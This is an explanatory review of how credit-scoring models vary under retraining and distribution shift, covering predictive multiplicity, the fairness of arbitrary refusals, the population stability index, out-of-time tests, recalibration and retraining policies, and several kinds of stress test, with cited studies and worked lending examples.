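*Leave-one-out Unfairness* (Black and Fredrikson, 2021) examined a much smaller change, the removal of one person from the training data. It defined a person's leave-one-out unfairness as the highest probability, over all single removals, that the person's prediction changes. In one experiment, small neural networks predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for creditworthiness. With all other sources of randomness held fixed, removing a 39-year-old service worker changed 603 predictions, including that of a 51-year-old self-employed graduate whom the original network had placed above $50,000 with 87% confidence.

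Removing a single training example affected up to 7% of cases across the datasets tested. With adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered inputs to the training data, it affected up to five times as many. A lender that uses adversarial training to protect a neural network against manipulation should therefore retest the network's stability afterwards.

### Results on credit data

The largest recent test, in *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025), used about 13 million US mortgages from Fannie Mae's public loan data, covering 2020 to mid-2024. A borrower with a 10% risk of falling behind either does or does not, and the training data record only the outcome that occurred. George, Needell and Ustun trained gradient-boosted trees to predict whether a borrower would ever be 30 days late. They then used the predicted probabilities to draw new outcomes for the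 same borrowers, retrained the model, and repeated the process to see how much each prediction varied.

For 98% of the loans, the variance was below 0.0001, a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The highest variance was 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 points, and borrowers who had actually fallen behind were more likely to have high values. Even small variations can matter for applicants near a cutoff. If retraining moved the example applicant's PD of 14.4% by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of one point, more than a quarter of the retrained models would lead to a refusal. Few lenders have millions of loans to train on, so most should expect more variation than these results show. The method also relies on the original model's probabilities being roughly right, because it draws the new outcomes from them.

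Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, compared the decisions of competing models on nine public datasets, most of them on credit risk. An automated tool trained up to 20 models on each dataset, including boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regressions. On average, 6.2% of the competing models disagreed with the best model about a case from the more common class, and 13.8% about a case from the rarer class, which in loan data is usually defaulters. Disagreement was close to zero where the models were over 90% confident and reached 50% to 80% near the decision cutoff.

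Two choices in the study make these averages hard to apply to a lender. First, the study counted any model with an ROC AUC within 5% of the best as a competitor. On a well-known set of German loans, this admitted models scoring 0.731 alongside one scoring 0.769, a gap that few lenders would ignore, so some of the disagreement comes from worse models. Second, the study used a PD cutoff of 50%, far above the 15% in the running example. The high cutoff may partly explain why recalibrating the models' probabilities reduced disagreement to about 2% for the common class and 8% to 10% for the rarer one. If only 7% of borrowers default, well-calibrated models give hardly anyone a PD above 50%, so they agree by approving almost everyone. Recalibration increased disagreement on two small datasets, which Cavus attributes to fitting the correction on fewer than 300 cases.

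A lender can measure stability on its own data by retraining the model many times, but changing only the seed is not enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 253 decision trees in each of several ways to predict whether people had a job. Trees that shared one training sample and differed only in seed and settings showed the least conflict between predictions. Training each tree on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the original data, showed about as much conflict as collecting fresh data each time. The study generously counted trees as comparable if their accuracy was no more than 10 percentage points below the best.

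*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) considers it impractical to expect companies to train many copies of a model. This concern is reasonable for large neural networks but much less so for boosted trees, and a modest number of copies can be enough. On data about US defendants, Frohnapfel and colleagues obtained an ambiguity of 48% from 500 retrained trees, compared with 52% from an exhaustive list of more than two million.

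### Stability of the reasons for a refusal

Lenders often have to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. A common method for identifying these reasons, SHAP, divides a model's score into a contribution from each input, measured against a typical case. In a linear model with unrelated inputs, each input's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

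For example, an applicant might have a ratio of 0.40 and 15 months in the job, when the average applicant has a ratio of 0.20 and 48 months.

| | PD | Contribution of ratio | Contribution of tenure | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.4% | 0.60 | 0.66 | Short time in job |
| Refitted model | 21.7% | 0.62 | 0.50 | High debt payments |

Both models refuse the applicant, but for different main reasons. Retraining can also invalidate advice on how to get approved. Under the original model, an applicant with 24 months in the job and a ratio of 0.33 could get approved by reducing the ratio to 0.31. If the lender had switched to the refitted model by then, the applicant's PD would be 15.5%, and the lender would refuse again.

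There is little evidence on this question from real credit data. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) trained XGBoost on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016, then used SHAP to rank the model's 18 inputs by average importance, once on loans from 2017 and once on loans from 2018. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 and shared nine of their top ten inputs. Both rankings came from the same model, so they give no information about retraining. An average over tens of thousands of loans can also stay constant while the reasons for individual refusals change.

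Instability is especially likely when inputs carry much of the same information. The interest rate and Lending Club's own risk grade, both used in Tiwari's model, overlap in this way, so two equally accurate models could rely on them in different proportions. A better test would be to retrain the model on bootstrap samples and report the share of refused applicants whose main reasons for refusal stay the same.

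### Whether an unstable decision is unfair

Black and Fredrikson give the example of someone in reasonable financial health who applies for a car loan, where approval depends on whether an unrelated person once applied to the same bank. Their argument that this is unfair can be set out in four steps:

1. An equally accurate model, built in the same way, would have led to approval.
2. The lender had no good reason to use its own model instead of that one.
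3. A refusal that depends on a choice made without good reason is arbitrary.
4. An arbitrary decision about something as important as a loan is unfair.

High ambiguity is weak evidence that another model would have led to approval. Marx and colleagues searched for models that reversed a particular person's prediction, and a developer might never have arrived at those models. Frequent reversals under ordinary retraining are much better evidence.

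A lender that chooses the model with the best validation score may still be choosing arbitrarily. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found in tests on medical data that models that did well in validation often did worse on the test set, so choosing the top scorer was arbitrary. A bank with a million loans can rank its models more reliably, though small differences in score will still be due to chance.

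The step from arbitrary to unfair is the most open to dispute, because many people consider a lottery, which is arbitrary, a fair way to divide something scarce among people with equal claims. But a lender refuses applicants on the grounds that they are too risky, and it has little basis for that judgment if half of its equally good models predict otherwise.

A common and correct reply is that any cutoff divides similar people, even if the model never changes. Someone with a PD of 14.9% gets the loan and someone with 15.1% does not. This accounts for much of the instability that Cavus found. But a fixed cutoff at least applies the same rule to both people, and the lender can justify it by its profits and losses. The reply also does not apply to people who seemed far from the cutoff, such as the graduate whose prediction had 87% confidence. It is unclear how common such cases are in lending,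 since Cavus found almost no disagreement at high confidence.

Another reply is that lenders can remove most of the instability by averaging many models. If retraining moves a PD with standard deviation s, and the movements of any two models have correlation r, the average of n models has variance

s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

Suppose the example applicant's PD averages 14.4% over all possible retrainings, with s equal to 0.5 percentage points. Using a single model then leads to refusal about 12% of the time, and averaging 25 independent models reduces this to practically zero. But models trained on the same pool of past loans share whatever is unusual about that pool, and if their estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the refusal rate is still about 5%. Averaging also helps much less very close to the cutoff: for someone whose PD averages 14.95%, even 25 independent models reduce the refusal rate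 only from 46% to 31%.

In experiments on US defendants, the thesis *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that combining many models greatly reduced arbitrariness and also improved accuracy. The corrections proposed in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) also reduce disagreement between models, but they give up some accuracy. Consistency can have social drawbacks too. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that when employers use different and partly arbitrary criteria, a person rejected by one can still find work with another. If all lenders used the same averaged model, they would all reject the applicants it wrongly scored as risky.

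Lenders can also send contested cases to staff, as Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend. If they referred everyone whose decision changes under any competing model, the share of applicants referred would equal the ambiguity, and at 44% this would overwhelm most lending teams. Referring only people with a conflict ratio above, say, 0.3 would be more practical. Review may not make the final decisions less arbitrary, however, because reviewers who see the model's score may follow it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, notes that earlier research had largely not tested this.

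## Distribution shift between training and use

Distribution shift occurs when the cases a model is used on differ systematically from those it was trained on. For example, a lender may fit a model to loans made at low interest rates and then use it when rates are high, or use it in a new region where it has opened branches. Retraining can change a lender's decisions even without such a shift, when all the loans come from the same market and years. The effect of a shift on the model depends on which part of the data has changed.

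### Covariate, label and concept shift

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Suppose the lender in the running example starts advertising to recent graduates. More applicants now have only a few months in their job, so the average PD rises. But people with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.30 and 24 months in the job still default 14.4% of the time, so the model's estimate for them remains correct. Errors are a risk mainly for applicants who resemble few of the past borrowers in the training data.

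Label shift is a change in the default rate while defaulters as a group, and repayers as a group, look the same as before. For example, a broker might start sending the lender more people who will default, all of them similar to earlier defaulters. This multiplies every applicant's odds of default, PD / (1 − PD), by the same factor:

factor = [new default rate / (1 − new default rate)] / [old default rate / (1 − old default rate)]

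If the default rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the factor is 2.25, and the example applicant's PD rises from 14.4% to 27.5%. The order of the applicants and the ROC AUC stay the same, but every PD from the old model is too low.

Concept shift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. If interest rates rise and many applicants have variable-rate debts, a given debt ratio becomes riskier. Suppose the true coefficient on the ratio rises from 3.0 to 4.0. The example applicant's PD rises to 18.5%, while the PD of someone with the same time in the job and no debts stays at 6.4%. The ranking of applicants by risk can also change. Someone who has just started a job and has a ratio of 0.15 was slightly riskier than the example applicant before the shift (14.8% against 14.4%), but is safer after it (16.8% against 18.5%).

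These definitions overlap. Label shift also changes the PD for given inputs, so some researchers would count it as a uniform kind of concept shift. Each of the changes described above would raise the default rate, so a rise does not show which one occurred.

Many correction methods assume pure covariate shift. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 study behind WhyShift, a tabular-data benchmark, for the finding that this assumption often fails in real datasets.

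### Outcomes seen only for approved borrowers

Lenders also create distribution shift by refusing applicants. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, so the example lender has no outcomes for applicants with 24 months in the job and a ratio above about 0.315. Any PD that a retrained model gives them is extrapolated from safer borrowers. This becomes a practical problem if the lender raises its cutoff to 20%, because it then lends to people unlike any in its data.

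If a lender approves applicants strictly by the recorded inputs, approved and refused applicants with the same inputs should default equally often. This no longer holds when staff overrule the score for unrecorded reasons. For example, loan officers may approve a few applicants with high debts because they know these people have savings. These borrowers repay well, so a model trained on them underestimates the risk of high debts.

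The best way to measure the problem is to approve some applicants at random, which few lenders are willing to do. If the example lender approved 500 people with an average PD of 25%, and lost 60% of the 10,000 each would owe at default, it would expect to lose 750,000, before counting interest from those who repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had a sample of randomly approved loans from Monedo, an online lender that normally approved 20% to 40% of applicants. They estimated each model's performance from past approvals alone, and compared the estimate with the model's performance on the random sample.

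The estimates of ROC AUC were typically wrong by 0.12 (root mean square error), which is more than the gap between most competing credit models. Estimates of the bad rate, the share of approved loans that default, were typically wrong by 3.6 percentage points. In a simulation where most applicants were bad risks, the bad rate estimated from past approvals was 1.4%, while the true rate was 21%.

Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error by including refused applicants in the test. Their method gives each refused applicant a provisional PD, for instance from the lender's current model, and uses it to draw a random outcome. It then calculates the performance measure on approved and refused applicants together, and averages the result over many draws. The typical error in ROC AUC fell to 0.01, and in the bad rate to 1.3 points. In the simulations, even badly distorted provisional PDs gave better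 estimates than ignoring refused applicants did.

Correcting the training data was harder. Of nine methods that Kozodoi and colleagues tried, five did worse overall than ignoring refused applicants. Their own method, which adds provisional labels for some of these applicants, did best, raising ROC AUC from 0.798 to 0.817. A lender with limited time should therefore correct its tests before its model.

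### The population stability index

Banks watch for shift mainly with the population stability index (PSI), which *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) calls the dominant tool in industrial practice. The bank sorts borrowers into bands, usually by score, and compares the share in each band now (the actual share) with the share when it built the model (the expected share):

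PSI = sum over bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose the expected shares of the low-risk, middle and high-risk bands are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the actual shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The low-risk band contributes −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022, the middle band contributes nothing, and the high-risk band contributes 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041, so the index is 0.063. By convention, a value below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 requires investigation, and a higher value may mean that the bank has to rebuild the model. This shift would require no action, although the high-risk band has grown by half.

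The index uses only the shares, so it cannot detect a change in outcomes. The table adds invented default rates for each band, in brackets.

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | PSI | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When built | 50% (3%) | 30% (8%) | 20% (20%) | – | 7.9% |
| Mix of borrowers changes | 40% (3%) | 30% (8%) | 30% (20%) | 0.063 | 9.6% |
| Defaults double in every band | 50% (6%) | 30% (16%) | 20% (40%) | 0 | 15.8% |

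The more harmful change, in how inputs relate to outcomes, leaves the index at zero. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, reproduced this on 590,540 online card payments. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and monitored five later periods with three measures that do not need labels, two of them based on the index. When he relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%, the readings did not change at all. This was certain because he had not changed the inputs, but it shows that these monitors cannot detect a change in the labels alone. When he instead added noise to three inputs, the monitors responded in every period.

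The customary limits also do not depend on the number of borrowers. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to a 1994 book by Lewis. In the paper's simulations with ten bands and 50 borrowers, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of trials although nothing had changed. With 500 borrowers and a real shift whose true index was 0.10, it almost never reached 0.25, as should be the case for a precise measurement. Whether a shift of that size justifies rebuilding a model is a business decision that cannot be settled by either limit.

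Statistical theory gives a better idea of how large the index can get by chance. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of current borrowers roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands. With three bands, chance alone would produce a value of 0.063 or more about one time in five for 50 borrowers, but almost never for 1,000. With a million borrowers, however, a significance test would flag shifts too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose that the bank state the largest change it can tolerate in any band, such as five percentage points, and then test whether the real change exceeds it. The worked example, in which two bands move by ten points, would fail this test if the sample were large enough.

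### Out-of-time tests and late outcomes

An out-of-time test directly checks whether a model still performs well after a shift, by training it on earlier cases and testing it on later ones. Many published studies instead split their data at random. Both parts then contain cases from every month, so the model has already learned from the economic conditions and approval rules behind the test cases. In fraud data, a random split can also put some payments from a stolen card in the training set and others in the test set. The model then scores well by recognising that card's pattern, which would not help it with the next stolen card.

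A random split is appropriate for some tasks. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people who use the same payment records. One is looking for past frauds that nobody noticed. A random split suits her because those frauds come from the same period as the known ones. The other wants to block new frauds as they happen, and a random split would overestimate how well his model will do.

The size of the overestimate varies a great deal:

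- On flight delays, random splits raised ROC AUC by an average of 0.057, as *Aeolus* (2025) reports.
- On advertising clicks, the gain was about 0.014 with one starting date and practically zero with another, according to *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026). With the first date, random splits also made calibration errors look 26% to 45% smaller.
- On loans, *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) found somewhat lower ROC AUC on later borrowers than on borrowers from the training period, but the three models it compared kept the same order.

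A lender cannot assume that any of these figures applies to its own data, so it has to run the test on that data, preferably from several starting dates.

An out-of-time test should also account for the delay before outcomes are known. Suppose a lender counts a loan as a default if the borrower falls 90 days behind within 12 months. On 1 January 2024, it has complete outcomes only for loans made by the end of 2022. If it trains a model that day and uses it throughout 2024, the newest training loan is one to two years older than the loans the model scores. Training on loans made up to December 2023 and testing on those made from January 2024 omits this gap, which makes the task too easy. For a realistic test, the lender would train on loans made up to the end of 2022 and test on those made in 2024, whose outcomes will be complete only at the start of 2026.

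The delay is shorter for card fraud, because customers usually report unauthorized payments within days or weeks. But Solozobov notes that banks also need time to validate and install a new model, so six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation. In the meantime, lenders can watch for early warning signs such as missed first payments, although the link between these signs and eventual default can also shift.

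Late outcomes can also distort the test data. Many studies use the public records of LendingClub, a US online lender, and usually keep only loans that have ended. A recent loan can appear in such data only if it ended quickly, through default or early repayment, so the recent default rate may be too high or too low. In Tiwari's version of the data, the default rate was 23.1% for 2017 and 15.8% for 2018, while the number of loans fell by two-thirds. The number probably fell because many of the 2018 loans were still running, in which case the lower default rate may be weak evidence about the borrowers.

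An out-of-time test covers only conditions that occurred, so a lender that wants to know how its model would perform in a recession deeper than any in its test data needs a stress test with hypothetical conditions.

### Tests on later loans and other tables

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) audited LendingClub data and found that a model can still rank borrowers by risk after a shift that makes its probabilities unreliable. They used recorded default as a proxy label for creditworthiness, which nobody observes directly. They tested whether the relationship between the inputs and this label had changed, and fixed their thresholds and rules of interpretation before looking at the results.

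One study trained logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on 134,804 loans from 2013, then tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. Between those years, the default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. ROC AUC did not fall; for the boosted trees, it was 0.652 on held-out 2013 loans and 0.659 on 2016 loans. But expected calibration error on the 2016 loans was between 0.071 and 0.081, because the models still predicted 2013 default rates.

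To find the cause, Shoeibi and colleagues added a single constant to every log-odds, chosen so that the average prediction matched the default rate of 2016. Calibration error fell by between 64% and 93%, roughly as expected under label shift. If label shift were the only change, the rise in the default rate would add about 0.5 to everyone's log-odds, raising the example applicant's PD from 14.4% to 21.7%. Lenders could not have used this correction in 2016, because they did not know how many of that year's loans would default. The rise in the default rate may also be partly an artefact, since the data exclude loans that had not ended.

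They then compared the old models with new ones trained on 2016 loans, on the same test loans. The new models' ROC AUC was only 0.008 to 0.016 higher, which suggests little concept shift. To check whether this comparison could detect concept shift, they simulated it by changing some of the 2016 labels according to a rule based on debt ratio and credit score. The comparison detected the shift clearly only when they changed 9.2% of labels, and only for the random forest. It missed changes to 4.6% of labels. The audit therefore makes a very large concept shift unlikely but does not exclude a moderate one.

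*Beyond IID* extends time-ordered tests to pre-trained models such as TabPFN. IID means "independent and identically distributed", the condition under which random splits make sense. The benchmark has 142 datasets, selected from 1,128 candidates, and splits each one randomly, by time or by group (such as a new hospital or country), depending on how the data would be used in practice. The candidates included datasets from TableShift, a 2023 benchmark that tested tabular models on populations different from those in their training data.

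The benchmark compared three pre-trained models with eight conventional ones, including boosted trees. On 70% of the datasets, at least one pre-trained model matched or beat every conventional model. The pre-trained models did much less well on time-based tasks, but dataset size explains most of this. More than half of the time-based datasets had over 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and the pre-trained models generally did badly on large datasets. Once the analysis controlled for size, time-based splits no longer made a significant difference. Splits by group still did, which is a reason for caution if a lender plans to enter a new country.

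These results rank models against each other and do not measure how much performance each one loses to shift, so the top-ranked model on later data could still perform much worse there than on data from its training period. Several of the researchers also develop pre-trained models that they tested, although the findings do not especially favor those models. The result on dataset size may matter most to large lenders, because TabPFN-3, which won the comparison of credit models by Baesens and colleagues, fell far behind on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows.

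### Recalibration, reweighting and retraining

A lender that finds a shift can correct the model's probabilities, give more weight to relevant past data, or fit a new model. The largest direct comparison on loans is by Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*. They used 1.35 million LendingClub loans, apparently from the same release as the audit by Shoeibi and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence. They trained XGBoost on loans made before 2010 and then tested four policies on each year from 2010 to 2018:

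- no update
- recalibration every year, using the outcomes of the previous year
- retraining every year on the previous three years
- updates only when the data had shifted, with the type of update depending on the size of the shift and the model's recent performance

They set the cost of each retraining at 5 units and of each recalibration at 1.

| Policy | Mean ROC AUC | Mean calibration error | Year-to-year change | Cost |
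|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered updates | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The year-to-year change is the average movement in ROC AUC plus the average movement in calibration error from one year to the next.

Recalibration takes little effort and suits label shift, where the model still ranks borrowers correctly. It cannot fix a wrong ranking, so ROC AUC stayed at 0.608. It also made performance less steady. Rahman and Tabassum used isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve from old scores to new probabilities, and suggest it followed the noise in each year's outcomes. Adding one constant to the log-odds, as Shoeibi and colleagues did, would probably follow less noise, but it can correct only an error that is the same for every borrower.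 Both methods work only if last year's defaults are a good guide to next year's.

Reweighting keeps the old data but changes how much each case counts. Under covariate shift, the correct weight for a case is the frequency of its inputs now divided by their frequency in the training data. In the three-band example, the weights are 0.8, 1 and 1.5, and the reweighted old loans give the correct overall default rate of 9.6%. If defaults also doubled within each band, the true rate would be 19.2%, but the reweighted loans would still give 9.6%.

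Reweighting cannot make up for missing outcomes either. In the Monedo experiment, reweighting the approved borrowers left the error in estimated ROC AUC at about 0.13, no better than ignoring the refused applicants.

A simpler approach gives more weight to recent cases, whatever their inputs, but makes the model noisier. If a lender has five yearly batches of 20,000 loans and halves the weight with each year of age, its estimates are about as precise as if it had 56,000 equally weighted loans instead of 100,000. Jeong and colleagues derived the best weights for a world that changes through many small random shocks. The expected extra error is proportional to the sum of the mismatch between the weighted past and the next period and the sampling noise from relying on fewer cases. Weighting all the data equally is best if noise dominates, but the weights should favour recent periods if the world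 changes quickly and data are plentiful.

They tested the method on 15 stock-market indices by predicting the next day's volatility, with weekly updates from 2006 to 2012. Its errors were significantly smaller than those from weighting all data equally or using only the last ten weeks. It did no better than exponential weighting, which finance firms already use and which halves the weight of data after each fixed period. With a half-life of nine weeks, one of their examples, data from a year ago count about 2% as much as the newest. Discounting old data this quickly may suit volatility prediction, but it would leave a lender with hardly any completed loans to train on.

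Retraining can correct how a model ranks borrowers as well as the probabilities it assigns them. In Rahman and Tabassum's comparison, it raised ROC AUC by 0.053, but this probably overstates the benefit for an established lender. The data begin in June 2007, when LendingClub was new, so the original model was trained on few loans, and the retrained models had both more and newer data. Shoeibi and colleagues found a gain of at most 0.016 from newer loans when the old model had already been trained on more than 130,000 loans.

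The cost of 45 units covers only the work of updating. It excludes the losses from using a worse model, which favour retraining, and the lending decisions that change by chance when the model is refitted, which count against it. A three-year window also discards data from the last recession once it is more than three years old, but a lender can avoid this by keeping some older loans at a low weight.

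Triggered updates appear to offer the best trade-off between cost and performance in the table. Their reported cost is 73% lower than that of yearly retraining, and their ROC AUC is only 0.020 lower. The saving is hard to check, however, because Rahman and Tabassum report a cost of 12 units but count only one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years, which would cost 7 units at their prices. They do not explain the other 5, which may be for the policy's initial training. The steadiness of triggered updates is also uncertain. The 95% intervals for the year-to-year change overlap almost completely, at 0.026 to 0.069 for triggered updates and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining. The intervals themselves are doubtful, because the method used to calculate them shuffles the order of the years, and the measured value for the no-update policy lies outside its own interval.

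Rahman and Tabassum also assumed that every outcome was available as soon as the year ended, although many of these loans ran for years. They chose the trigger thresholds by comparing 23 update schedules on the same nine years they used to score the policy, which no lender could have done in 2010. A fairer test would choose the thresholds on the years up to 2014 and score the policy only on later years.

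## Stress tests for predictive models

Past data cannot show every condition a model will face, because even a long history contains only a few recessions. A lender may have records of a million loans from one financial crisis, but all those borrowers went through the same fall in house prices and the same government response. The records show how that crisis affected different borrowers but reveal very little about how the next one might differ.

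In a stress test, the tester chooses the bad conditions. Suppose a recession adds 0.5 to every borrower's log-odds of default in the running example. The approved applicant, with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.30 and 24 months in the job, now has a true PD of 21.8%. The application is unchanged, so the model's estimate is still 14.4%, below the 15% cutoff, and the lender still approves the loan. If the lender loses 6,000 on a default and breaks even at the cutoff, it earns about 1,060 on a good loan. The recession therefore turns an expected profit of 40 on this applicant into an expected loss of about 480. To avoid loans with an expected loss, the lender would have to refuse everyone with an estimated PD above 9.7%.

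### Scenario tests

A scenario test has four steps:

1. Describe a bad period in economic terms, such as a doubling of unemployment and a 10% fall in incomes.
2. Translate it into changes in the model's inputs and in the link between inputs and default, using past recessions where possible.
3. Rescore the altered records with the existing model and cutoff.
4. Calculate the defaults and losses that would follow, and compare them with a limit set beforehand.

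The second step largely determines the result, as the example applicant shows.

| Scenario | Model's PD | True PD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recession | 14.4% | 14.4% | Approve |
| Income falls by 10% | 15.7% | 15.7% | Refuse |
| Log-odds of default rise by 0.5 | 14.4% | 21.8% | Approve |
| Both | 15.7% | 23.5% | Refuse |

A recession stress test has to change the outcomes as well as the inputs. A tester who changes only the inputs assumes that the model's formula stays correct in a recession, so the model appears to perform well.

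A fuller scenario also includes the lender's response. *An extendable, integrated, and dynamic approach to forecasting and stress-testing credit risk* (2026) simulates a lender that makes fewer and smaller loans at higher interest rates when conditions worsen, while write-offs rise. The default rate in this scenario departs from the baseline immediately and eventually settles above 11%. That figure depends on the stressed settings, so lenders can plan for it but can't use it to judge how likely such a period is.

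Some models cope with conditions far outside their training data. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) trained models on a period when unemployment was between 4.4% and 5.6% and house prices were rising, then tested them on loans from a crisis with 10% unemployment and a 13% annual fall in house prices. Adding unemployment and house prices to the inputs raised ROC AUC by 0.017, although the paper had identified extrapolation as a risk beforehand. In the pandemic, however, these inputs no longer improved on the other new features in the model. ROC AUC also measures only how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, so the gain doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities of default were high enough.

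### Worst-segment tests

A model can do well on average but badly for one group. In a worst-segment test, the tester searches for the group where performance is lowest. The table shows how far the model underestimates defaults in each part of an invented portfolio.

| Borrowers | Share of portfolio | Observed minus predicted default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Employed, a year or more in job | 60% | 0 points |
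| Employed, under a year | 20% | 1 point |
| Self-employed, a year or more | 15% | 0 points |
| Self-employed, under a year | 5% | 10 points |

The overall error is 0.7 points. If the lender tolerates 3 points, the model passes a check on all self-employed borrowers (2.5 points) and a check on everyone with under a year in the job (2.8 points), but fails a check on self-employed borrowers with under a year in the job.

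Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, developed a test that does not require anyone to name the groups in advance. The tester chooses some attributes and a minimum group size α, and then estimates

W(α) = highest average loss over all groups that contain at least a share α of cases

The tester fits a second model that predicts the first model's loss from the chosen attributes, ranks fresh cases by predicted loss, and averages the loss over the worst fraction α. Li and colleagues also correct for errors in the second model. The ranking must use predicted loss because, if the tester ranked borrowers by actual outcomes, the worst 5% would be people who defaulted unexpectedly, and every model would fail.

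In the table, W is 10 points for the worst 5% of borrowers and 5.5 points for the worst 10%. It falls to the 3-point limit at 22.5%, so the lender can say the model is within tolerance for every group at least that large. The minimum group size should depend on how the model will be used. For a dosing model for warfarin, a blood thinner, Li and colleagues chose 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

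When a lender searches many small segments, at least one will look bad by chance. For example, among 200 segments of 100 borrowers, all with a true default rate of 10%, the worst will typically show a rate of about 19%. The lender therefore has to confirm any weak segment on separate data. It also has to consider how well any model could do there, since outcomes in some groups are harder to predict. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports both difficulties in health records. None of the training methods it compared, including several designed to protect the worst-off group, consistently beat ordinary training. A lender may therefore be unable to fix a weak segment by retraining the model, and may have to refer those applicants to staff.

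### Reverse tests and the choice of distance

In a reverse test, the tester starts from an unacceptable loss and looks for the smallest change that would cause it. The lender in the three-band example has 50%, 30% and 20% of its borrowers in the low-, medium- and high-risk bands, and an overall default rate of 7.9%. Suppose a rate of 12% would eliminate its profit.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define stability as the size of this smallest change. They measure size by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance, which for bands is

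KL distance = sum over bands of new share × ln(new share / old share)

If only the mix of bands can change, the nearest mix with a 12% default rate is 29% low risk, 26% medium and 45% high risk. A credit manager can judge whether the high-risk share could more than double. Namkoong and colleagues argue that reverse tests are easier to use than worst-case tests because people find it easier to name an intolerable loss than a plausible size of shift.

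But the recession in the running example would also raise this lender's default rate to 12%, by adding 0.5 to the log-odds in every band without changing the mix. A reverse test that changes only the mix would not find this scenario.

Distributionally robust evaluation has the same weakness. The tester fixes the size of the shift and calculates

worst-case loss = highest expected loss over all distributions Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

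where P is the distribution of the training data, D a measure of distance and ρ the largest distance allowed. The table applies both tests to the three-band lender, using KL distance throughout.

| What can change | Highest default rate within a distance of 0.05 | Distance needed for a 12% default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the share of each band | 10.0% | 0.174 |
| The weight of each loan, depending on whether it defaulted | 17.7% | 0.010 |

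The lender passes in the first row and fails badly in the second, although both rows use the same data, formula and limit of 0.05. The second row allows the default rate within each band to rise, as happens in a recession.

Stress tests based on KL distance can only reweight cases already in the data, because the KL distance to any distribution with new kinds of cases is infinite. Optimal-transport distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, measure how far records have to move, so tests based on them can include borrowers with higher debts than any in the data. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches by setting separate penalties for altering and reweighting records. An infinite penalty on altering limits the test to changes in the mix of cases, while an infinite penalty on reweighting limits it to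 altered records, such as mistyped incomes. The paper's suggested formula does not allow changes to recorded outcomes.

Li and colleagues argue that researchers often choose distances between distributions for mathematical convenience, which makes the resulting shifts hard to interpret. Their own test amounts to a distributionally robust one that simply caps each case's weight at 1/α times its original value.

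Extreme losses are also hard to estimate from any sample. Namkoong and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of loss distributions, estimates of stability become less reliable as the chosen loss moves further into the tail, and that no statistical method avoids this. A reverse test is therefore more reliable for moderate losses than for the extreme losses that threaten a bank.

### Tests proposed by bank model validators

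Large banks employ validators, who check models independently of the people who built them. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes how validators can combine several of these tests. In the paper, "robustness" means a model's response to small input errors, and "resilience" means its accuracy after a change in the borrowers or the economy.

Their robustness test is a sensitivity test like the one for random data errors, but it also checks that changing the format of an application makes no difference at all. They treat high sensitivity as a sign that a complex model has fitted noise in its training data, and suggest simplifying the model or averaging several models.

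The resilience tests compare the model's performance across periods and groups of borrowers, and simulate events such as an economic downturn. Validators also identify the inputs that most affect its output, measure how far those inputs' distributions have shifted, and review the model if the shift exceeds a limit.

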